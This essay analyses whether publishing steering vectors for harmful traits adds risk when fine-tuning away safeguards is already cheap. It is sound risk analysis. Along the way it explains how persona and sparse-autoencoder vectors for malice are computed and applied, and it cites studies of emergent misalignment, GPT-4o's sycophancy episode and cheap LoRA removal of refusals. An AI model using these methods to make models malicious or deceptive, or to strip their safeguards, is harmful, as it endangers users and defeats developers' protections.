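# Does publishing steering vectors for harmful traits add risk when harmful fine-tuning is already cheap?

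## What is being compared, and what marginal risk means

A steering vector is a list of numbers that changes how a language model behaves when added to the model's internal calculations. Researchers have computed such vectors for character traits such as malice, deceptiveness and sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them regardless of the facts), and some have posted them online. Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to post a vector that makes one particular, freely downloadable model more malicious. Colleagues could use it to check her results or study how malice arises in a model, but a stranger could use it to run a malicious chatbot. The usual argument for posting is that the stranger doesn't need the vector, because anyone who can download the model can also cheaply retrain it to do harm on request.

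The argument compares steering with fine-tuning, two ways of altering a language model. A language model processes text through a series of layers, whose calculations depend on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers set by training. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download, run and alter its weights. As the model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes the weights or attaches a small trained add-on to them. Developers use training to give a model its safeguards, especially the tendency to refuse harmful requests, and anyone who has the weights can use more training to remove those safeguards.

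Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protective techniques can at best make removing them laborious. They report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to remove safeguards, and that nobody can recall the copies. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list steering with fine-tuning and model editing among the modifications a developer should expect, and judge that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against the full range of these modifications.

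### The formula and an example

Risk in the ordinary engineering sense combines the chance of a harm with its size. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI systems by means of risk budgets, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm over a stated period. On that definition risk is not a fixed property of a model taken by itself, since it varies with the data, the computing power and the conditions of use. The same holds for a file of numbers. Its marginal risk is the expected harm in a world where the researcher posts it, minus the expected harm in a world where she does not:

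marginal risk = Σ (pᵢ′ × hᵢ′) − Σ (pᵢ × hᵢ)

Here i runs over everyone who might misuse the model. pᵢ is the chance that person i causes harm while the vector is private, and hᵢ is the size of that harm. The primed letters are the same quantities once the vector is public. The baseline is what these people could do without the publication.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 people want a malicious chatbot. 900 get one by writing a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) or by downloading a model someone else has altered. Another 60 fine-tune a model themselves, and the remaining 40 fail by every route. The researcher then posts her vector, and 5 of the 40 manage to use it. If the other 960 can use it too, the vector has 965 potential users, but only 5 of them had no other way to get a malicious chatbot. If each person with a malicious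 chatbot has a 1 per cent chance of doing one unit of harm, expected harm rises from 9.6 units to 9.65. The marginal risk is 0.05 units, about half a per cent of the expected harm before publication.

This small result assumes that the other 960 do no more harm with the vector than without it. If the vector instead gives them a nastier or more dependable chatbot, and everyone's chance of doing harm rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, expected harm is 965 × 0.011, or about 10.6 units. The marginal risk is then just over 1 unit, about twenty times the earlier figure, and nearly all of it comes from people who never needed the vector to get started. Even if the 960 became only about half a per cent more effective, they would add as much expected harm as the 5 newcomers. A count of newly enabled people can therefore be badly misleading, and whether a vector works better than a system prompt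 or a fine-tune may matter more than how many people lacked both.

Some real risk tests count only the newcomers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) quotes Meta's 2025 safety framework, under which a model reaches the critical threshold only if a given threat scenario would not occur without that particular model. In the example, such a test would count the 5 and miss any change among the 960.

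Williams and colleagues, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI, studied companies that reserve the right to relax their precautions when a competitor's are already weaker. Their conditions for misuse risk to stay the same after such a step also apply fairly well to publishing a steering vector. Misusers would have to know about the dangerous tool that already exists and be able to switch to it easily, and the two tools together would have to offer nothing beyond what either offers alone. Williams and colleagues think the last condition is unlikely to hold and call the others questionable. In the example, some of the 40 may be failing only because they have never heard of altered models, and they could learn where to look from a much-discussed paper with a file attached. Some of the 60 may apply the vector to their own fine-tuned models.

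### Where the idea comes from

The notion of marginal risk entered the debate about open models largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). Other industries had similar rules earlier; European transport regulation, for instance, has a principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The paper sets out a six-step framework based on threat modelling in computer security. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of that harm happens without open models, and examines existing defences against it. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily new defences could meet it, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete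 in six of the studies. They added that this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient as evidence of increased risk.

They also worked through two cases of their own. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, since attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for sexualised images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made such forgeries possible, but open models can be tuned to depict a specific person, and once somebody posts a model tuned for this, people with no particular skill can use it. The image case is the more troubling precedent for publishing a trait vector, because part of the added risk came from ready-made files.

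Kapoor and colleagues did not present their framework as a complete rule for release decisions. It provides no way to weigh the benefits of a release against its marginal risk, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. If publishing her file carries a small positive marginal risk, the researcher still has to weigh that risk against what other people could learn from the file before deciding whether to keep it private.

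### The rising baseline

The main objection to this reasoning is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. In the invented example, 40 people could not get a malicious chatbot. If eight researchers each post a vector that helps a different 5 of them, each researcher can truthfully report a tiny effect, yet after the eighth release all 40 can get one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that, for open-weight models in general, small increases in marginal risk can add up to a substantial increase in overall risk. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a slippery slope in which people accept progressively more dangerous models. It rejects comparison with every other available model because many of those already lack sufficient safeguards.

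The forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives the bluntest version of this criticism. It points out that a developer can make any worrying increase in risk smaller by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. A commenter gives an extreme example with made-up figures. Three developers each have an 80 per cent chance of building a system able to kill everyone, and the first such system has a 90 per cent chance of doing so. The total risk is 89.28 per cent. With two developers it would be 86.4 per cent, so the third can claim to have added less than three percentage points.

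Subtracting a baseline is still the right way to measure what one release changes, but the objection shows that it isn't enough to use only whatever is online that day as the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* proposes that developers state whether they measure against a world without modern AI systems or one that includes the most dangerous models already available. The choice greatly affects the risk attributed to a trait vector. Measured against a world without modern AI, the risk from a malicious chatbot built with the vector includes all the harm that the underlying model makes possible, most of which the researcher did not cause. The vector may add almost no harm to the present world, where the model and its altered copies already circulate. The researcher needs this second comparison to decide whether to release her file, while anyone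 monitoring the field as a whole needs both. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend has shifted the proper threshold for release.

How the increase is stated also matters. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating it in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. A 0.5 per cent increase in malicious chatbots could be trivial or serious, depending on what each one can do.

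### OpenAI's gpt-oss study

In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights and published a study that had contributed to the decision. In that study, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) argued that testing a model as released has a key flaw, because a determined attacker will alter it first. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. To simulate such an attacker, they fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and in attacking computer systems.

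The altered gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. Wallace and colleagues compared its capabilities with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" danger threshold, and of three open-weight models then available, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though some of its leads were small enough to be due to chance, and on most of the tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. SecureBio, an outside nonprofit, helped run further tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 and some 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. On computer attacks, no version of gpt-oss did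 better than o3, and none of the models completed the simulated-network exercises without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

The comparison had gaps that bias it in different directions. OpenAI applied harmful fine-tuning only to its own model, so the study understates what an attacker could get out of rival open models. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was and, if anything, strengthens the case for release. On the other hand, Wallace and colleagues had limited training data and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss. Many of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the dangerous task, some with margins of error several points wide. The study also compared models only by their test scores, leaving out other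 differences such as how easy each is to fine-tune. In terms of the formula, it helps estimate how much harm one strong attacker might do, but provides almost no evidence about how many attackers there are or what the weaker ones would have used instead.

Wallace and colleagues raised the problem of a rising baseline. They wrote that developers should also consider absolute risk, since a series of releases could push the frontier to high or critical levels without any single clear jump. OpenAI also could not take back its release of gpt-oss-120b, which Casper and colleagues reported was being downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site where people share models. Wallace and colleagues faced a smaller version of the researcher's dilemma in their own study. They outlined their method because they judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed what an attacker might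 learn from it, but they did not release the altered weights.

### Which baseline

OpenAI named its comparators, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no shared standard for choosing them. Organisations measure marginal risk against earlier states of the world, their own previous models or competitors' models. A trait vector has at least four possible comparators, and the choice among them changes what the comparison measures.

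| What the misuser would do without the published vector | What the published vector could add |
|---|---|
| Write a system prompt that demands the trait | No saving in effort, so any gain has to come from a stronger or steadier trait |
| Compute a vector from the model's own activations | The work and knowledge of computing it; the effect is the same if the vector is the same |
| Fine-tune the model | The cost of training and of assembling examples, plus or minus any difference in effect |
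| Download an altered model that someone else has posted | Little or no saving in effort, so any gain has to come from a trait that the posted models lack |

The right baseline for each person is the best of these options that they would actually have used. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who never work with the weights directly, through skilled developers and professional teams, to actors with resources like those of a model's developer. They stress that the tiers interact. A professional team can strip a model's safeguards once and post the result for ordinary users to download. Comparing the published vector only with home-made fine-tuning will therefore exaggerate how much the vector helps most people, who had an easier route, and may still miss how much it helps those who had no route at all.

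These risks are hard to quantify. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the baseline from historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review, then estimates what language models add. The historical record for open-weight models is thin because nobody can monitor their use centrally, so figures like the 900, the 60 and the 40 have to come from assumption or from indirect evidence, such as how many altered models are in circulation.

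### Losing refusals and gaining a trait

"Harmful fine-tuning" is a loose term that covers different kinds of changes. One kind removes a model's refusals, so that it will help with a crime when a user asks, perhaps in the same civil tone it uses to help with a tax return. Another gives the model a malicious trait, so that it may threaten or mislead a user who didn't ask for anything like that. At least in principle, either change can occur without the other. For example, a model with a malicious trait might still refuse to explain how to break into a network.

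The two changes appeal to different misusers. Someone who wants help with a break-in needs compliance and accuracy, and has no use for an assistant that deceives its own user. Someone who uses a chatbot to defraud other people, torment them, or flatter them into dependence may want the trait itself. This second kind of harm grows with the number of people the chatbot talks to, so a single operator with a large audience can have a large hᵢ. An accident at OpenAI partly illustrates this. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind its public chatbot, and outside evaluators then found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm, though nobody had set out to remove the model's refusals. OpenAI restored the earlier version, which was possible only because the weights had never left its control.

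The gpt-oss study covered refusals and capabilities but did not test for malice, sycophancy or deceptiveness, so its reassuring result does not carry over to a trait vector. The same caution applies to the thousands of altered models that Casper and colleagues mention. People made these models to disable safeguards, so they are an obvious baseline for any file that removes refusals, and such a file can add little to what is already available to download. They are an equally good baseline for a trait vector only if a model without refusals will also adopt and maintain a malicious character when instructed to in a system prompt.

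## How a trait vector is made and applied

To make a trait vector, researchers usually use system prompts to instruct a model to behave in a certain way, record its activations while it does so, and compute from them a vector that can later produce the behaviour without the instruction. Chen and colleagues described this procedure in 2025 under the name "persona vectors", and most later work on trait vectors follows it with small changes. The easier it is for misusers to repeat these steps, the less a researcher keeps from them by withholding a harmful vector.

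### From a written description to a vector

The procedure needs only a trait's name and a short description, as Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A capable language model turns the description into pairs of opposing system prompts, one that asks for the trait and one that discourages it. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) used the pair "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline" for the character of a strategic planner. The model to be steered then answers the same questions under both prompts. The standard version uses five pairs of prompts and 20 questions, which makes 200 responses, according to *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026).

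Models do not always follow such instructions well, so researchers often screen the responses before using them. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used a second language model to score every response from 0 to 100 for altruism. The researchers kept a pair only if the response meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and the other scored below 50. *Persona Matters* (2026) also required a score of at least 50 for coherence, that is, for being fluent and to the point.

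The rest is arithmetic. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes one list of activations per token. For each response, the researcher averages these lists over all the tokens at a chosen layer. She then averages the results over the responses that show the trait, does the same for the responses that do not, and subtracts the second average from the first:

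v = (1/n₊) Σ aᵢ⁺ − (1/n₋) Σ aⱼ⁻

Here aᵢ⁺ is the averaged list for the i-th response that shows the trait, aⱼ⁻ is the list for the j-th response that does not, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of responses in the two groups. To apply the vector, the software that runs the model adds a multiple of v to the activations at that layer whenever the model produces a token:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations the layer would normally pass on, h′ is the list it passes on instead, and α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the trait, and a negative α pushes it away.

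Suppose a toy model has only three activations at the chosen layer, and the trait is formality. Two formal responses have average activations of (3, 1, 4) and (5, 1, 2), and two informal ones have (1, 2, 3) and (1, 4, 3). The group averages are (4, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 3), and subtracting the second from the first gives v = (3, −2, 0). The third number differed between the two formal responses, perhaps because they were about different subjects, but averaging removed the difference. If the activations during a new reply are (2, 2, 5), steering with a strength of 0.5 changes them to (3.5, 1, 5), and the later layers use these new values. A strength of −0.5 gives (0.5, 3, 5) and a more casual reply.

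This works because language models tend to represent concepts as directions in their activations. Lambert traces the idea to Word2vec, an early system that turned words into lists of numbers, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" was close to "queen". The first steering methods subtracted the activations for a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), averaging over many examples made the vectors more robust. Researchers can also add vectors for several traits, each with its own strength.

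The subtraction captures every consistent difference between the two groups, whether or not it belongs to the trait. If the formal responses were also longer, v would partly reflect length. Zeng, Emami and Choi caution in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) that a vector can steer a model successfully without being the only or the complete representation of the trait.

The formulas also don't specify the layer or the strength. Zeng and colleagues tried up to 30 combinations of the two for each of 53 traits, most of them harmless, in the open-weight models Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The layer that most often worked best differed between the two models. *Persona Matters* avoided this search by steering every trait at a layer about halfway through the model.

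### Vectors from a sparse autoencoder

A researcher can also find a harmful direction without describing the trait in advance, by using a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to split a model's activations into many parts called features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Each feature has a direction, a list of numbers as long as the list of activations. Multiplying each active feature's direction by its level of activity and adding the results roughly reproduces the original activations. One public autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 4,096 activations per layer, has about 131,000 features and uses 64 at a time. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most strongly, and they can use its direction as a steering vector.

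Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. For example, one version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on wrong car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. The researchers compared the activity of 2.1 million features before and after such fine-tuning and selected 1,000 whose activity had risen. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

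The most effective feature, which they named "toxic persona", responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned versions less malicious. Steering with this feature produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, and steering with one of those did cause factual errors.

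Nobody outside OpenAI could apply these directions, because the company never released GPT-4o's weights. Other researchers soon trained and released autoencoders for two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and found similar features there. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues extended this work to four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), using only public autoencoders. They started with the features whose activity rose most after harmful fine-tuning, then used the features' labels to narrow these to 25 to 39 candidates per model. About one in five candidates made a well-behaved model give misaligned but coherent answers, though the size of the effect varied widely between models. The earlier researchers had also reported three of the four features that worked in Llama.

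To check that these results did not come simply from disturbing the model, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 features per model, chosen at random from the same pool of strongly changed features. These almost never produced coherent misalignment, so the choice of direction matters a great deal. Finding a good direction took some trial and error, because a large rise in a feature's activity did not make it more likely to steer the model well, and steering outside the main layers they studied had much weaker effects.

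### Vectors from a fine-tuned model

Someone who has both a harmful fine-tune and the original model can compute a vector from the difference between them. The researchers behind *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) ran both models on identical prompts and averaged the change in activations over N prompts:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ(fine-tuned) − aᵢ(original))

Each aᵢ is an average over tokens for the i-th prompt. Adding v to the original model's activations approximates part of the fine-tuning's effect.

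If every harmful fine-tune moved the activations in the same direction, a single file could reproduce what they had in common. Some evidence suggests that they do. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on several fine-tunes of one model, each trained on different data. The vectors from these fine-tunes had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). All the fine-tunes were light modifications of the same released model, so the result does not extend to other models.

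*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) shows that the agreement can fail even among fine-tunes of one model. A fine-tuned model misbehaved less when the researchers removed its own misalignment direction from its activations, but more when they removed a direction computed from a sibling trained on insecure code. Adding a published vector to a differently fine-tuned copy of the same model may therefore have unexpected results.

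### A vector fits one model

The three numbers in the formality example would be meaningless in any other model. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per layer and Qwen 2.5 7B has 3,584, so software cannot add a vector made for one to the activations of the other. Even when two models have the same number of activations per layer, the same position can stand for different things, because each model develops its own way of representing information during training.

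Even closely related models differ enough to weaken a vector moved from one to another. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) took vectors that improve reasoning and swapped them between sibling models with the same number of layers and activations. In one family, vectors from two siblings gave the base model 38 and 32 per cent of the improvement it got from its own vector. These vectors were trained rather than made by subtracting averages, and they did not concern character, so the figures are only a rough guide to how well a trait vector would transfer.

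Researchers can translate vectors between models by learning a mapping from one model's activations to the other's. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), translated vectors kept much of their effect, although they appeared to work at best as well as vectors computed in the target model itself. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reported more mixed results. Translated vectors that made a model reply in another language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Translation is not an obvious shortcut for a misuser, since someone able to build such a mapping could probably compute a new vector more easily.

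### Too much strength destroys coherence

Raising the steering strength increases the trait only up to a point. In the formality example, a strength of 10 would turn (2, 2, 5) into (32, −18, 5), although every number in the sample responses was between 1 and 5. The later layers were not trained on such values, so the reply may turn into nonsense.

Izawa and colleagues measured this in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with six traits, including malice, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Both amplifying and suppressing a trait eventually reduced coherence, but amplifying reduced it sooner and more steeply. For five of the six traits, scores on a standard multiple-choice knowledge test moved by no more than half a per cent, even at strengths that had already made the model's prose incoherent. Judging a steered chatbot by those scores would therefore make it seem more usable than it was.

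This loss of coherence limits some kinds of misuse more than others. A chatbot meant to defraud people has to sustain a believable conversation, whereas one that posts abuse may not need to. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that responses steered strongly enough to be misaligned were sometimes incoherent or ended abruptly. It compares adding a single vector to using a "blunt instrument" and notes that full fine-tuning can change behaviour more subtly. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues therefore both looked for the strongest effect that kept incoherent responses to 10 per cent or less. Lambert adds that steering too strongly may eventually weaken the trait itself.

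Better techniques may loosen this limit. Izawa and colleagues steered only a few small components within a layer instead of the layer's whole output, and kept more coherence for the same amount of the trait. This was the best of the five options they compared in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. But the exceptions on Llama came when they amplified the safety-related traits, which a misuser would most likely want.

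### Applying the file

A vector has no effect until someone adds it to the activations of a running model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes steering as "white-box" control, which requires access to the model's internals. People who can only exchange text with a model cannot apply a vector, whether they are using a company's chatbot or renting access to an open-weight model from a hosting company. To use a malice vector, a misuser has to run the model on hardware they own or rent, with software that lets them change the activations. They can then offer the steered chatbot to any number of people, who need no skill and may not know about the steering.

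A trait vector is small enough to send in an email or print in an appendix. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, one layer's vector is 4,096 numbers, which take up about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits (two bytes) each. Vectors for all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B would take up about 260 kilobytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model's weights at the same precision.

### What withholding the file keeps back

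Suppose the researcher with the malice vector publishes her method but not the vector file. A reader who can run the procedure needs only the model and a description of malice to make the vector. In February 2024, Willison's *Representation Engineering* called such vectors "surprisingly easy to both create and apply". The reader may not even need to write the prompts, since Izawa and colleagues took theirs from an earlier project for four of their six traits.

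Most of the remaining work is the search for a good layer and strength. In Zeng and colleagues' study, a full search took between 3 and 13 hours per trait on a single high-end graphics processor. Other researchers are trying to shorten the search. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), for instance, uses the geometry of the activations to reduce the number of settings to try. Withholding the file and its recommended settings therefore adds about half a day of computing for a reader with the necessary skill. It is a greater obstacle to someone who could load a finished file but could not carry out the procedure, though even with the file that person would need the model and software that can steer it.

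The argument that anyone can recompute the file is incomplete, because the procedure depends on responses that show the trait. If a model's safeguards make it refuse to give such responses, the researcher has nothing to average. Zeng and colleagues had this problem with one harmful trait in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Qwen3-8B. They eventually obtained a working vector for gpt-oss-20b by a less direct method and chose not to release it. Because they withheld it, anyone else who wants that vector has to find such a method as well as do the half day of computing.

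The same dependence on prompts affects how much a published vector adds to what misusers can already do. If a model will act maliciously when a system prompt tells it to, almost anyone with the right skills can compute a malice vector for it, but they could also simply use the system prompt. If the model refuses to play the role, both the prompt and the standard procedure for making a vector fail, so a published vector could offer a misuser something new. The claim that withholding vectors is pointless is therefore strongest for traits that a system prompt can already produce.

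Vectors from the other two sources raise different obstacles for someone trying to recompute a withheld file.

| Source of the vector | What someone needs to recompute it |
|---|---|
| Difference between two groups of responses | The model, a description of the trait, and responses that show it |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | An autoencoder for that model, and either the feature's number or the time to search for it |
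| Difference between a fine-tuned model and its original | The same harmful fine-tune, or the means to train a similar one |

Withholding a single vector from a public autoencoder may achieve nothing. The autoencoder's file contains the direction of every feature, so a paper that gives a harmful feature's number has in effect published the vector. Vetter and colleagues defended their work partly on the ground that they used only public models and autoencoders, and that methods of harmful fine-tuning were already published, but they withheld their fine-tuned models and training data. A vector computed from a private fine-tune like theirs is harder to reproduce exactly, but anyone who trains a similar model to get one will already have a harmful model.

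A published method also stays useful for longer than a published vector. Many of these experiments used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, and a vector for either becomes less useful as people move to newer models. The method also applies to any newer model that can be prompted to show the trait.

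## What cheap harmful fine-tuning achieves and costs

The usual defence of publishing a trait vector depends on harmful fine-tuning being cheap, and published figures indicate that it is. Researchers have removed a large open-weight model's refusals for a few dollars' worth of computing. But they were specialists, and they were trying to make the model compliant rather than malicious. Other experiments show that fine-tuning can also make a model malicious, though less predictably.

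### How LoRA makes fine-tuning cheap

Most of a language model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices, and each layer multiplies its incoming activations by several of them. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of these numbers. The training software must store extra values for each number it adjusts, so training takes far more memory than running the model. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) puts the memory needed to fully fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 gigabytes, roughly that of ten high-end graphics processors.

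Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this expense. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving each original matrix W₀ as it is and training only a correction, which is the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A. For an input x, the adapted model computes

h = W₀x + BAx

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k. Whoever does the training chooses the rank r, which is small. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero at first and the model behaves as it did before fine-tuning.

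Suppose W₀ is a 3×3 matrix and the update BA has rank 1. B is a single column, such as (1, 0, 2), and A is a single row, such as (0, 1, 1). For the input (2, 1, 3), A gives 0×2 + 1×1 + 1×3 = 4, and multiplying B by 4 gives a correction of (4, 0, 8). If W₀ turns this input into (5, 1, 2), the adapted matrix turns it into (9, 1, 10). For the input (2, 1, −1), A gives 0, so the output doesn't change.

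The correction resembles steering because it adds a multiple of a fixed list of numbers. In steering, someone sets the multiple in advance, but here it depends on the text the model is processing. A higher rank lets the correction combine several such lists, and a typical fine-tune adds corrections to many matrices. A fine-tuned model can therefore learn to change its behavior in some situations but not others.

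In the toy example, LoRA trains six numbers instead of nine. The saving is far larger for a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B and A hold 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent of the original count. Adapting two such matrices in each of 32 layers would mean training about 4.2 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they fill about 8 megabytes. That is a thousand times the size of a one-layer steering vector for the same model, but still small enough to email.

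Hu and colleagues used LoRA to cut the memory needed to train GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file saved for each new version shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The adapted models performed about as well as fully fine-tuned ones. On a standard set of language tests, a smaller model called RoBERTa averaged 87.2 after LoRA trained 0.3 million parameters, compared with 86.4 after full fine-tuning of all 125 million. They suggested that adapting a trained model requires only a simple change to its weights, even when the weight matrices are very large.

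Later researchers saved more memory by storing the frozen weights at lower precision. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) report that a 70-billion-parameter model then needs 70 to 80 gigabytes, or as little as 35 at the lowest precision they mention. Such a model fits on a single high-end graphics processor, which anyone can rent by the hour.

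### The price of removing safeguards

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two models on small sets of harmful examples. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 rate the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. After training on ten examples, the share of replies rated 5, the most harmful, rose from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, and from 0.3 to 50 per cent for the open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat. Training on larger sets raised Llama's share to about 80 per cent.

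Fine-tuning also weakened safeguards when nobody was trying to remove them. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and the share of worst-rated replies rose from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent. Some fine-tuned models in circulation may therefore be less safe than their makers realise.

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, looked for the cause of such losses inside a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B. As they trained it on ten harmful examples, harmful requests activated the directions associated with refusal less and less strongly, and the directions shifted. They propose a form of fine-tuning that protects these directions. It could help a well-meaning developer avoid weakening refusals by accident, but someone planning misuse would have no reason to use it.

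Lermen and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger model, Llama 2-Chat 70B. The original refused 744 of 783 harmful questions, and the fine-tuned version refused 5. Its scores on two general tests didn't fall. Without any fine-tuning, a simple prompting trick cut the refusal rates of Llama 2 models to between 35 and 55 per cent on another set of questions.

Volkov repeated the exercise on Llama 3 the following year, and the model's scores on exam-style tests dropped little. He estimated that the computing time needed to remove safeguards had fallen from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024. He expected costs to fall by a further factor of two to ten in 2025.

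Clark's newsletter *Import AI 454* describes a more recent example, an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 from April 2026. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. An expert in attacking AI systems reduced its refusals on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, from 100 to 5 per cent. The altered model would give detailed instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. It appeared to keep nearly all its capabilities, though Clark does not say which tests support this.

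The reported prices cover different things.

| Model | Reported cost | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | Under $0.20 | OpenAI's charge for fine-tuning |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B (2023) | Under $200 | Renting one graphics processor and generating the training examples |
| Llama 3 70B (2024) | Under $2.50, for 45 minutes | Renting one graphics processor |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Under $500, with about ten hours' work | Computing only |

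Lermen and colleagues put the cost of altering a model with 70 billion parameters at $200, and less than a year later Volkov put it at $2.50. Better software accounts for some of the difference, but the two figures aren't comparable. The first includes the cost of producing training examples. The second covers only processor time, and Volkov reused examples from earlier projects, including the one by Lermen and colleagues. Someone starting from nothing would have to make or find a similar collection.

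The 20-cent figure is even less useful as a baseline for open-weight models, because Qi and colleagues altered GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, where the company could later screen the training examples or withdraw access. The Kimi figure is the most informative about recent models, since Clark thought K2.5 was probably the best large open-weight model at the time. Many individuals could afford the computing bill even for that model.

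Refusal rates also don't measure how good the help is. Volkov points out that a model can score highly on this kind of test while producing gibberish, because the test counts attempts to answer. The harmful answers from his altered models looked reasonable, but he had not yet rated them systematically. The prices therefore show how cheaply someone can make a model attempt harmful requests, but not whether its answers are good enough to be useful to a misuser.

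### Larger models give removal more effect

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at the nonprofit FAR.AI tried to measure both willingness and knowledge in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025). They built software that removes a model's safeguards and tests the model before and after. They applied it to Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and to Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

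They did not want to publish a test made of real weapons questions and correct answers, so they multiplied two indirect measures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge, whose questions are themselves harmless. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. The "safety gap" is how much the product of accuracy and compliance rises when someone removes the safeguards.

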